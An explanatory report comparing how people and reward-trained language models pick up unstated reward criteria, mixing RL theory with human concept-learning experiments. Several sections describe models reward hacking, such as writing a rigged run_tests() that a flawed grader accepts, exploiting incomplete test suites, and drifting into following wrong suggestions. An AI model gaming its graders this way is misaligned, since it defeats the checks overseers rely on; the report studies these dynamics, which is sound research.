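# How quickly people and reward-trained AI models learn a reward criterion nobody states

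## What it means to learn an unstated criterion, and how speed is counted

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries things and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. Developers use it to shape language models, and the rule that sets the reward often includes criteria that the instructions leave out. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by an AI training company, gives a simple example. A language model received requests such as "Write a short response about the benefits of exercise", along with conditions: exactly five sentences, no commas, everything in lowercase. A program checked the conditions and computed a score, which it raised whenever the response contained the word "silver". No prompt mentioned this bonus, and the word had nothing to do with exercise, but it still spread through the model's responses.

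The extra reward for "silver" is a hidden criterion, a feature that raises reward but is never stated in the instructions, prompt or feedback. Song, Baah and colleagues (2022), in *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, also studied hidden criteria, in people. They asked 102 participants to build icons by choosing a colour, a shape and a texture, and awarded points more often for icons with certain features, which the participants had to discover. Each game allowed 30 attempts. Whether the model or the person learns faster depends on what we accept as having learned and what we count to measure speed.

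### How a reward changes a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes training as a loop. Each round starts with a prompt from a fixed collection. The model writes several complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader then gives each rollout a number. For questions of taste, the grader is usually a second model trained to imitate human preferences. For mathematics and code, Lambert explains, it can be an ordinary program that compares the answer with the right one or runs unit tests, which are short automatic checks of whether code gives the correct output.

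The next step compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, this comparison is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward for its prompt) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards for its prompt

Finally, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. This makes every word in a rollout slightly more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive, and slightly less probable if it is negative. Each adjustment is one training step, and the loop then repeats with the adjusted model.

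A small calculation shows how training can reinforce the use of "silver". Prime Intellect combined the two rewards with a weight w, making the total (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score, where the hidden score is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that w is 0.3, that eight rollouts all score 0.8 on the visible conditions, and that one of them happens to contain "silver". That rollout then totals 0.86 and the other seven total 0.56. The mean is about 0.60 and the standard deviation about 0.10, which gives the rollout with "silver" an advantage of roughly +2.6 and each of the others −0.4. Lowering w to 0.03 would leave these advantages unchanged, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which here comes entirely from the bonus. If the visible scores also differed, those differences could outweigh a small bonus.

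The update gives every word of the eighth rollout equal credit, so "silver" gets no more than "the". Over many groups, "silver" accumulates more credit than the words around it because it keeps appearing in rollouts that score higher than others in their group, while the surrounding words vary. If none of the eight rollouts contains "silver", or all of them do, the word doesn't affect any rollout's advantage, and the model learns nothing about it from that group.

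A person building icons sees a point appear on the screen and can think about it. In this kind of training, the score never appears in the model's input text and affects the model only by changing its weights.

### Why a criterion counts as hidden

The score that drives training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for an intended objective that is hard to measure directly. Reward hacking means gaining a high proxy reward without achieving that objective. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) count a programming solution as a hack when it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete test suite that sets the reward and below 0.1 on a complete suite not used in training. By that standard, a model can learn a hidden criterion without hacking anything. For example, a flawless five-sentence response about exercise that includes "silver" meets every request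 and also earns the bonus. Prime Intellect still calls the spread of "silver" hacking.

"Silver" is an example of a criterion unrelated to the task. It is hidden in a strict sense, because nobody could work it out by thinking about exercise.

Other criteria hold only for certain inputs, so the learner has to pick up a condition as well as a feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style that ChatGPT users could select. The instructions for that style called for playful language, not creatures, but the reward favoured responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Even the people who set the reward did not know about this criterion. It applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them, so the model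 had learned the feature without the condition. However, the habit had a second way to spread, because OpenAI also found goblins in the example texts it used for a later stage of training.

A flaw in a grader creates a hidden criterion that nobody wants. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on programming problems whose prompts state that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The prompts never show that function. A model can write its own run_tests() that approves anything, and the grader gives full reward when this test passes. The prompt describes the task correctly but omits that the grader also accepts a rigged test. Such a criterion is easier to guess than "silver", because a model trained on a lot of code may write a rigged test before it has ever been rewarded for one.

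### Learning from outcomes and learning from text

Guesses of that kind complicate any measurement of speed, because a learner can discover a criterion without rewards. It may read about the criterion in a prompt, a document or a grader's written comments, and a single sentence could then replace thousands of outcomes. A learner that learns from outcomes alone has only its attempts and the reward each one received.

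Many experiments give the learner partial information about the criterion. The prompt that Deng and colleagues used includes the name of the test function. In some runs Prime Intellect added an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours, which hints strongly at silver without naming it. Song and colleagues told their participants the exact reward probabilities and, in half the games, how many of the three dimensions mattered, but not which dimensions or which features. The 29 adults in *Exploring Feature Dimensions to Learn a New Policy* were told only to gather as many points as possible. Comparing a well-briefed person with an unbriefed model would measure the difference in their instructions as much as the difference in how quickly they learn.

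The past outcomes a model learns from can be text in its prompt. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played several games in a row with the earlier games still in the prompt, and some found a hidden way to win even though their weights didn't change.

### Acting on a criterion, predicting it and stating it

"The model has inferred the criterion" can mean that the model's behaviour follows the criterion, or that the model can predict whether the grader will reward a given attempt. In the most demanding sense, it means that the model can state the criterion in words, which is called articulation.

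The weight update makes rewarded responses more probable without requiring the model to predict or describe anything. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) had a model write recipes and lowered the reward for each of five common ingredients, including garlic and butter, that appeared. The prompts never mentioned a ban. The share of dishes that contained none of the five rose from 4% to about 92%. But when Agarwal asked the model to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and that it would avoid, it named an average of 0.07 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. To name them, the model had to write words that training had taught it not to write, so the result shows that it did not report the rule, but not that it had no access to it.

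A learner can also predict what will be rewarded before acting on it. Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model that saw the problem statements but not the tests, and during training they asked it direct questions about particular solutions. By about step 47 its answers showed that it understood what the grader would accept, and by about step 103 they described ways to exploit it. Sustained hacking, defined as at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations, began only around step 164. One plausible reason is that judging a finished trick is easier than producing one in a new solution. However, the two earlier step numbers depend on how two other language models rated the answers, and asking about a grader may prompt reasoning that the model would not otherwise have produced.

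Researchers disagree about whether people learn to choose well before or after they can say what they know, and much of the dispute concerns how to ask them. Most of it involves the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players learn from wins and losses which decks are worth choosing. The original researchers asked players to tell them everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. As *Emotion-based learning* recounts, they identified a "hunch" period in which players had conscious but poorly formed impressions. Maia and McClelland thought the questions too vague. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they instead had players rate each deck and estimate its average result, and argued that players acquire knowledge of the game early on. Fernie and Tunney (2013) asked their questions after every ten trials and concluded, in *Learning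 on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, that knowledge comes first. Questions at that interval can show when knowledge emerged only to within ten trials. Song and colleagues asked for the rule once, after the thirtieth trial, so their data cannot show when a player could first have named it.

How a person learns also matters. Someone who tests one candidate rule at a time (serial hypothesis testing) can state the rule while acting on it. A person who instead adjusts the estimated worth of many features after each outcome (incremental value learning) may start to favour the right icons before any rule comes to mind. Song and colleagues found evidence that people combine both methods.

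### Outcomes, rollouts and training steps

Studies of people count trials, while studies of models usually count training steps. The numbers can look alike: a game in the icon experiment lasted 30 trials, and Prime Intellect trained for 100 steps. To compare them one has to convert both into outcomes, where an outcome is one reward received for one attempt. A trial yields one outcome, and so does a rollout. A training run yields:

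outcomes = training steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt

Prime Intellect used a batch size of 128. If that figure counts rollouts, 100 steps come to 12,800 outcomes, more than 400 times as many as the person had.

Steps are also a poor unit for comparing models, because the number of rollouts per step varies. Agarwal drew eight rollouts for a single dish at each step. Deng and colleagues collected more than 19.3 million rollouts over about 75,000 steps, with 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 rollouts per question and a batch size of 1,024, which makes 16 questions per step if the batch again counts rollouts.

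| Source | Outcomes per step or trial | Outcomes in 100 steps or trials |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (people) | 1 | 100 (a game stops at 30) |
| Agarwal | 8 | 800 |
| Prime Intellect | 128 | 12,800 |
| Deng and colleagues | about 257 on average | about 25,700 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 1,024 | 102,400 |

"100 steps" can thus mean 800 outcomes or 128 times as many.

Measuring speed also requires deciding when the criterion counts as learned. For models, this is the onset, the first training step at which a stated share of rollouts satisfies or exploits the criterion. Deng and colleagues set the share at half, and Beigi and colleagues set it at a quarter. They also define a hack differently. Deng and colleagues include failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that come with a rigged test, while Beigi and colleagues count only solutions that pass the incomplete tests and fail the complete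 ones. The same run could therefore reach onset much earlier under one definition than under the other.

Even a careful count of outcomes misses two differences between people and models. A person can change course after every outcome, but all the rollouts in a batch come from the same version of the model, so 128 outcomes may produce only one change. Outcomes also vary in how informative they are. A random icon contains any given colour one time in three. If only one response in 500 mentions silver, about one in four batches of 128 will include such a response, and the other batches carry no information about the word. In Agarwal's runs, 38% to 50% of steps produced eight equal scores and no update. Any count of outcomes therefore needs to be accompanied by the baseline rate, which is the share of rollouts that satisfy the criterion before training begins.

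## What theory predicts about the number of outcomes needed

The minimum number of outcomes any learner needs depends on how many rules might be true and how much each outcome reveals about them. Information theory measures both in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the list of candidates, so finding one rule among N equally likely ones takes log2 N bits. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a theoretical work on how much an agent must learn about its environment, applies the same measure to an agent that will face one of K known arcade games and needs at most log K bits to identify which one.

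### The fewest outcomes any learner needs

In Song and colleagues' icon game, each of the three dimensions either doesn't matter or has one rewarding feature out of three. That allows 4 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 63 rules, or 5.98 bits. If outcomes were reliable and every icon split the remaining rules evenly, six outcomes would be enough.

The outcomes in the game are noisy, however. An icon with all the rewarding features pays 80% of the time and an icon with none of them pays 20% of the time, so even a player who knew the rule couldn't predict every outcome. The unpredictability of an event with probability q, in bits, is

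H(q) = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

and H(0.2) is 0.72. That leaves at most 0.28 bits per outcome for learning about the rule. Dividing 5.98 by 0.278 gives 21.5, so a player needs at least about 21 outcomes on average to become nearly certain which of the 63 rules holds. A player who is content with a good guess can stop earlier.

Most outcomes carry less than this maximum. When a player knows that one dimension matters, there are nine possible rules and any first icon satisfies three of them, so the chance of a reward is 40% and the outcome carries H(0.4) − H(0.2) = 0.25 bits. When all three dimensions matter, two thirds of icons contain one or two rewarding features and are rewarded 40% or 60% of the time, close to a coin flip. The first outcome carries only 0.08 bits and there are 27 rules to tell apart, so even an ideal learner would learn this game much more slowly.

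A language model can write almost anything, so the list of candidate criteria is far longer. *Bit by Bit* describes the number of bits needed to identify a complex environment as typically infinite or exceedingly large. But the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates take 20 reliable yes/no answers, or about 72 with the noise of the icon game. The bigger difficulty is that an ordinary response tests very few candidates. If the hidden criterion is one of 20,000 words, outcomes are reliable, and each response tries 60 new words, the first success comes after about 170 responses on average. About six more responses are then enough to identify which of the 60 words caused it.

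Researchers who train language models make a similar calculation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a widely used training library, estimates that reinforcement learning yields roughly one bit per episode (one rollout and its reward). That is about the most a yes/no reward can provide, and *bits per sample*, an essay on reinforcement learning efficiency, argues that the yield is far lower for most of training. If one rollout in 500 earns the reward, an outcome carries at most H(0.002), or about 0.02 bits, on average. A score with many levels can carry more.

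*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that so little information can be enough because the single bit is about success at the task, while most of the much larger amount of information in ordinary text is about other things. This argument is weaker for a hidden criterion. The model received the reward for "silver" mixed with the score for sentence counts and commas, so each outcome was only partly about "silver".

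In a small test on a personal blog, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, the number of episodes needed to learn from yes/no rewards grew roughly as N^0.89, where N is the size of the problem, while learning from the correct answers took two episodes. Growth close to N, rather than log N, is expected when each wrong guess rules out only one answer.

### Models of people searching for a rule

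Psychologists have several models of how a person might search for a rule, and they differ mainly in how many candidates the person considers at once. The ideal learner considers all of them. After each outcome it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of every candidate by the chance that the candidate gave to that outcome:

new probability of a rule ∝ old probability × chance of this outcome if the rule is true

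In the game with nine rules, each rule starts with an 11% probability of being the right one. If the first icon earns a reward, the three rules it satisfies rise to 22% each and the other six fall to just under 6%. Noise keeps any rule from reaching zero, but every outcome changes all nine probabilities. This method requires memory and arithmetic, which is one reason to doubt that people use it with 63 rules.

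All-or-none models make the opposite assumption. Restle, and later Bower and Trabasso, developed them in the 1960s for experiments in which people sorted cards or figures and learned after each attempt whether they were right. The learner holds one hypothesis and keeps it while it works. After an error the learner draws a new hypothesis at random, and with probability c the new one is correct. If the learner starts with a wrong hypothesis, the number of errors before the solution follows

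P(k errors) = c × (1 − c)^(k − 1)

and its mean is 1/c. With N equally likely hypotheses and no memory for the ones already tried, c is 1/N, so the learner makes N errors on average. If a wrong hypothesis gives the right answer half the time by luck, those N errors take about 2N trials. For 63 rules that means about 126 trials, against six for the ideal learner. The model also implies that performance stays at chance level until the last error and then jumps to perfect, because a learner with a wrong hypothesis has made no partial progress.

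This model works only when an error proves a hypothesis wrong. In the icon game the correct rule fails one time in five, so a player who dropped a rule at its first failure would soon abandon the right one. The serial hypothesis testing model that Song and colleagues fitted therefore includes some patience. The player estimates how well the current rule has paid since adopting it:

estimate = (rewards + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

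and keeps the rule with probability

P(stay) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (estimate − θ)))

where θ is the payoff rate the player regards as acceptable and β is how sharply the player reacts to falling short of it. With θ = 0.5 and β = 10, one unrewarded trial brings the estimate to 1/3 and the chance of staying to 16%. Four rewards in five trials bring the estimate to 0.71, and the player still abandons the rule 10% of the time.

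Serial testing is fast when there are few possible rules. If a player spends three trials on each wrong rule, switches at random and recognizes the right rule at once, the search takes about 21 trials with nine rules and about 183 with 63. Only the nine-rule search fits into a 30-trial game.

Incremental value learning avoids the list of rules entirely. It uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning, and stores one number for each feature:

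new value = old value + η × (reward − predicted reward)

The predicted reward is the sum of the values of the features in the icon, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose all values start at zero and η is 0.1. A red plaid circle is rewarded, so red, circle and plaid each rise to 0.1. A red dotted square is then not rewarded, so red drops to 0.09 while square and dots fall to −0.01. Red is now below circle and plaid, even if red is the rewarding feature. Over many trials, the rewarding feature reaches the highest value because the features shown with it keep changing, just as "silver" gained more credit than the words around it.

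In the version that Song and colleagues fitted, the values of features missing from the current icon also shrink towards zero, and the player is more likely to choose icons with higher predicted reward. The advantage of this method grows with the number of dimensions, since three dimensions give nine values against 63 rules, and six would give 18 values against 4,095 rules. The method is slow in simple cases because a low learning rate needs many outcomes to build up a clear preference, while a high one lets a single unlucky outcome undo earlier learning. Separate values also can't represent a rule that rewards only a particular combination of features, and the method has no natural way to use a hint such as "only one dimension matters".

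A hybrid of the two methods tests one rule at a time but uses the learned values to pick the next one. The chance of switching to a given rule is proportional to exp(β × the summed values of its features). This model best matched people's choices in the icon game. A player who uses this method tries fewer bad rules than one who ignores the values, because rules with recently rewarded features are more likely to be tested next.

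### How fast training spreads a rewarded feature

For a model in training, the number of outcomes needed depends on how often its responses already satisfy the criterion. This baseline rate, written p0 from here on, takes the place of the number of candidate rules, because the model stores neither a list of rules nor a separate value for each feature.

The feature first has to appear in a rollout. If each rollout has the same chance p0 of containing it, the first appearance takes 1/p0 rollouts on average, but the number varies widely by luck. If one response in 500 mentions silver, the word would appear within about 350 rollouts in half of all runs, and it would still not have appeared after 1,500 rollouts in one run in twenty.

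We can use the group-relative advantage to work out how quickly the feature then spreads. The derivation below is this report's own. It assumes that the hidden criterion alone determines the reward (1 if the feature is present and 0 if not), that a single number in the model controls the feature on all prompts, and that each step is small and follows its expected direction.

Let p be the current share of rollouts with the feature. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

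with the feature: √((1 − p)/p)
without it: −√(p/(1 − p))

At p = 1% these are about +9.9 and −0.1. Rare successes get a large boost.

The number that controls the feature is its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The standard update pushes z by (1 − p) times the advantage for a rollout with the feature, and by −p times the advantage for a rollout without it. The first kind makes up a share p of rollouts and the second a share 1 − p. Adding the two contributions gives

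expected change in z per step = k × √(p(1 − p))

where k is a constant that reflects the learning rate and how strongly the model's weights affect the feature. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p itself grows by k × (p(1 − p))^1.5 per step. Summing from p0 up to one half gives

steps to reach 50% = (2/k) × (1 − 2p0) ÷ √(p0(1 − p0))

For a small baseline rate this is close to 2/(k√p0), so a feature that is 100 times rarer takes about ten times as long.

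The formula also predicts a rise that looks sudden. When a feature starts at 1% of rollouts, almost three quarters of the time it takes to reach 50% passes before it reaches 10%, and only about an eighth passes between 25% and 50%. So if the baseline rate is low and studies count the same behaviour, it should matter little whether they define onset as a quarter or a half of rollouts.

Real groups are small, and this changes the result for rare features. In a group of G rollouts, the chance that at least one has the feature is about G × p0 when p0 is far below 1/G. With groups of eight and a baseline rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups contain no example. These groups add nothing to the reward-driven update, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) also notes. When exactly one rollout in a group has the feature, its advantage is √(G − 1), however rare the feature is. For groups of eight that is 2.65, which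 matches the value of about +2.6 in the earlier "silver" example. Because the advantage stops growing as the feature gets rarer, it can no longer make up for the missing examples, and the learning time grows as 1/p0.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives an exact expression for the average weight that a finite group places on success. Combining this expression with the equation for z gives the following times to reach 50%. Each entry is the number of steps multiplied by k, so only the ratios between entries are meaningful.

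| Baseline rate | Very large groups | Groups of 64 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 20 | 23 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 142 | 387 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 1,280 | 3,790 |

Group size hardly affects the number of steps needed to learn a common feature. For a rare feature, training with groups of 64 takes about a third as many steps as training with groups of eight, even if the total number of rollouts per step is the same. The calculation does not include the number of rules that a person might consider.

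### Where the formula can fail

The first assumption is often false, because hidden criteria are usually rewarded alongside visible ones. Suppose the hidden bonus has size b, and the visible scores in a group have standard deviation s and are unrelated to the feature. The standard deviation of the total reward is then √(s² + b²p(1 − p)). While the feature is rare, this is close to s, so the advantage no longer grows as the feature gets rarer. The time to reach 50% becomes roughly s/(b × k × p0), which grows as 1/p0 even in very large groups. Halving the bonus now doubles the time, whereas the size of the bonus didn't matter in the earlier "silver" example, where the visible scores were all equal.

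The square-root formula therefore describes a favourable case, in which groups are large enough to contain examples and visible scores hardly vary. If either condition fails, 1/p0 is the safer prediction.

Published work supports the central step. Davis and Recht showed that with yes/no rewards, GRPO approximately performs gradient ascent on arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a rewarded answer. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and multiplying it by p(1 − p), the rate at which p responds to z, gives the same √(p(1 − p)). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves this for infinitely large groups. Neither result gives the number of steps, which also depends on how each update changes the model's behaviour.

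The dependence on the baseline rate is the least certain part of the derivation. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an idealized update that multiplies the probability of every possible response by exp(η × advantage), where η is the learning rate. The average amount of any feature then changes by about η times its covariance with the reward, meaning how strongly the two vary together among responses to the same prompt. For the yes/no feature above, with GRPO's scaling, p itself grows by η√(p(1 − p)) per step, without the additional factor of p(1 − p) that slowed down rare features. The baseline rate then barely matters, since reaching 50% takes 0.93/η steps from a baseline of 10% and 1.51/η steps from 0.1%.

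The two predictions differ because the idealized update raises the probability of every response that contains the feature, including those the model has never written. A real update uses only sampled rollouts. It affects other responses to the extent that the model's weights connect them, so rewarding "silver" in a text about exercise also makes it more likely in a text about cooking. If that connection is strong, one rollout that happens to contain the feature could have the effect of many, and the square-root formula would overestimate the number needed. The feature would still take 1/p0 rollouts to appear for the first time.

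Wang and colleagues tested their forecast in 54 training runs. They changed how much a reward model, the learned grader, rewarded headers, bold text, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, and computed the expected effects before training. The covariance explained 82% of the change in formatting and length after 200 steps. It also correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecasts agreed across starting models. This is good evidence for the covariance rule, although the main analysis left out two of the eight edited reward models because they made response length grow uncontrollably. It is weaker evidence about rare features, since a typical response already contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers.

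Many training runs also include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, with this penalty, the odds of success in each round equal the starting model's odds multiplied by a factor that is smaller when the penalty is stronger. A strong penalty could therefore keep a rare feature rare indefinitely, whereas the formula above assumes that the feature eventually takes over.

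### Features that spread without earning anything

The covariance rule has a consequence for what counts as having learned the criterion. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact version of it, which turned out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a feature that can be read off the text, the equation is

change in the average level of the feature = covariance of the feature with ω

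where ω is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Nothing in the equation requires the feature to cause the reward. If it tends to occur in responses that score well for other reasons, it spreads too.

They first checked this in a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and a second trait was correlated with that quality but earned no reward itself. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not change.

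The team then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. One hundred updates, or 12,800 outcomes, were enough to produce this behaviour. An observer who saw only the model's behaviour might conclude that the grader rewarded agreement.

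The Price equation holds for any update, because it only describes how a change in probabilities adds up. Its agreement with the measurements shows that the sampling was accurate, but the equation can't predict how large ω will be. Predicting the speed requires an assumption about the update, such as the one Wang and colleagues made.

### Why training amplifies instead of ruling out

The difference between an ideal learner and a model in training is clearest when every response fails. If 128 responses about exercise all miss a reliable bonus, an ideal learner rules out every word in them and tries different ones next. The model in training learns nothing about the bonus from those responses and goes on writing much as before. A person who has failed repeatedly with red icons can deliberately build a blue one, but the training algorithm has no such step. The model's exploration comes from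 randomness in its word choice and from what it already tends to try.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares reward-based training to Bayesian updating. A pattern of thinking becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, and its starting likelihood acts as a prior. The comparison fits because both processes multiply a starting weight by a measure of success. But Bayes' rule can raise the probability of a rule the learner has never acted on, because the alternatives failed, while reward-based training first needs a sample of behaviour that follows the rule. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the starting model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, the algorithm can't make progress, no matter how sophisticated it is.

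Hints from outside the rewards, such as a prompt that names the test function, raise p0 in the formula because they change what the model samples.

Starting probabilities also determine which of several rewarded behaviours comes to dominate. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, built toy models with three possible actions, where the update to each action is proportional to its probability multiplied by its advantage. If two actions earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, so the more probable one gets the larger update. Geodesic proved that under smooth, noise-free training the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing. When actions were sampled, two runs from the same starting point, with both actions equally likely, could end up favouring different actions because of luck in the first few steps. Larger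 batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

A second toy simulation is relevant to flawed graders. An honest solution earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1. If the two start out equally common, the model learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the model first learns the honest solution and only later switches. The switch is delayed because the hack's advantage, its reward minus the average reward, shrinks. When nearly every attempt fails, the average is close to 0 and the hack's advantage is almost 1. Once honest solutions dominate, the average is 0.8 and the advantage is only 0.2, so each hack changes the model about a fifth as much. These simulations leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would weaken this effect.

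Under smooth training, the toy model always reaches the highest-reward action eventually, so a favourable start delays the hack but doesn't prevent it. The delay can vary enormously. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes an example with three actions, in which the worst starts with a probability of 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, training came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When those two starting probabilities were swapped, the second-best action became dominant first, and training needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

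That example used exact updates, so unlucky sampling can't explain the delay. In tasks with several successive decisions, the best action can even become less likely at first. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a case in which the weight on the best early action keeps falling until the later decisions have improved. A hidden criterion that gives reward only after a chain of unusual steps could be much slower to learn than predicted from its baseline rate. The single-number derivation leaves out competing actions and chains of steps, so it accounts for neither kind of delay.

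Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way, but one implication follows directly from how rewards work. If two versions of a rule earn the same reward on every training prompt, no number of outcomes can distinguish them, and the model's starting tendencies determine which one it adopts. For example, "use creature words" and "use creature words when the Nerdy instructions are present" earn identical rewards if every rewarded prompt contains those instructions. A person might guess that the instructions matter and test a prompt without them, but a model trained only on prompts that contain them gets no outcomes that show whether they matter.

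## Laboratory experiments in which people find a hidden rule

Psychologists developed the all-or-none models for card-sorting studies, which are one way to measure how many outcomes people need to find a hidden rule. In these concept-identification tasks, the cards differ in several ways, and a student has to find out which difference determines the category.

In *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, Trabasso and Bower (1964) had 120 junior-college students learn a hidden rule that sorted cards into four categories. The figures on the cards had five dimensions with two values each: colour, shape, size, the position of the figure and the position of a line. Colour and shape together determined the correct category. Forty students had to find both dimensions and made 18.7 errors on average. The other 80 knew one of the two from the start, and averaged 8.6 errors if they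 had only shape left to find and 12.6 if they had only colour left.

Among the students with one dimension to find, average accuracy rose smoothly, from 56% in the first five trials to 80% in trials 21 to 25 and 96% in trials 46 to 50. An average can rise smoothly because each student learns gradually, or because students jump from guessing to knowing on different trials. To tell the two apart, the researchers aligned the students' results by the trial on which each student solved the problem, then examined the trials before it. In their earlier studies with two categories, accuracy before the solution stayed at 50%.

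*Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification* (Trabasso and Bower, 1966) reports nearly the same pattern in a larger experiment with 220 students. Accuracy in the ten trials before the solution averaged 52.4%, slightly but significantly above chance, and did not rise significantly over those trials. *A fundamental property of all-or-none models* tested the all-or-none account on seven experiments with children, adults and rats. It found substantial support, but in some of the experiments performance changed before the last error, contrary to the account.

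### Changing the rule without telling the student

Bower and Trabasso had also tested the all-or-none account by secretly reversing the answers. A student sorted cards for five or ten trials, and at the next error the experimenter swapped the two categories, so that red cards, for example, now belonged in the blue cards' old category. These students made about as many errors before solving the problem as students whose answers never changed, although the swap should have set back anyone who was gradually learning to link red with the first category. In a third experiment, the experimenter swapped the categories at every second error and said "correct" each time, and the number of errors students were told about still matched the control group's. Before solving the problem, then, students seemed to have made no partial progress that a reversal could undo.

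The 1966 experiment changed which dimension mattered for one of its four groups. For the first group of students, only the shape of the figure counted, and for the second, only the position of a dot. The third group could use either, because the two always agreed. For the fourth group, the experimenter switched the rule between shape and dot at every second error, choosing the new rule to fit the student's answer and calling that answer correct.

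| What decided the category | Students who solved it | Errors they were told about | Estimated chance of solving after such an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 96% | 5.9 | 16% |
| Dot position | 96% | 10.1 | 10% |
| Either one | 99% | 4.1 | 24% |
| Alternating between them | 90% | 6.8 | 14% |

A learner with no memory for rejected rules should find the alternating version as easy as the version in which either dimension works, because if the learner picks the dimension that is currently wrong, the experimenter soon switches the rule to it. The students made 6.8 errors instead of 4.1, so they must have remembered something. Trabasso and Bower could reproduce the result by assuming that a student who sees evidence against a dimension sets it aside for three or four errors, then forgets rejecting it.

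Since guesses are right about half the time, 5.9 errors correspond to roughly 12 outcomes and 10.1 errors to roughly 20. Five dimensions and two ways to assign the categories gave ten simple rules, which an ideal learner could tell apart in three or four outcomes. Students with little practice needed several times that many, even with perfectly reliable feedback and a complete list of the dimensions.

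### Reading a hypothesis from choices

A student's accuracy shows when they have found the rule, but not which wrong rules they tried first. To identify those, Levine used blank trials, on which the student chooses but receives no feedback, in *Hypothesis behavior by humans during discrimination learning* (1966). *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks* (Kenoyer, 1970) explains that Levine gave feedback only on every fifth trial of 16. With four two-valued dimensions there are eight simple rules, and four blank trials allow 16 patterns of choices. Levine arranged the figures so that eight of those patterns each matched exactly one rule and the other eight matched none. The rule a student was following could therefore be identified from four blank trials, without asking the student.

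In a version with eight dimensions, about 91% of the patterns matched a rule, whereas random choices would match one half the time. Levine also found, as Halff (1971) reports in *The Differential Effects of Stimulus Presentation During Error- and Success-Feedback Intervals*, that a student's current rule predicted their choice on the next trial with feedback about 95% of the time. Students kept their rule after 94% of successes and dropped it after 99% of errors.

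Levine's students also remembered much more than the first all-or-none models allowed. A perfect learner would halve the list of possible rules after each outcome, and a learner without memory would never shorten it. According to Kenoyer, the estimates for Levine's students were considerably closer to perfect halving. The students also held the right rule more often when more of their earlier answers had been correct, although an error was just as informative. Levine proposed that people keep several candidates in mind and, before answering, set aside those that would have led to the other answer. If the answer is right, the remaining candidates are ready to use, but after an error the student has to recall the discarded ones and loses some of them.

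An experiment by Kenoyer and Phillips supports the idea that people learn from successes. They told some participants "right" on each of the first three trials, whatever the answer, and then scored later trials by the only rule consistent with those answers. On the later trials 97.6% of the answers were correct, whereas a person who learns only from errors would still have been guessing.

Halff measured how much memory matters after an error. Forty University of Michigan students each did 12 practice problems and then solved 16 more. Each problem had eight dimensions and 16 possible rules, and four well-chosen outcomes were enough to identify the correct one. After an error, students who saw only the word "WRONG" moved to the correct rule about 21% of the time. Picking one of the 16 rules at random would have given 6%, and using only the latest outcome would have given 12.5%. The share was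 28% to 31% when the screen also showed the correct figure after an error. Showing the figure after successes made little difference.

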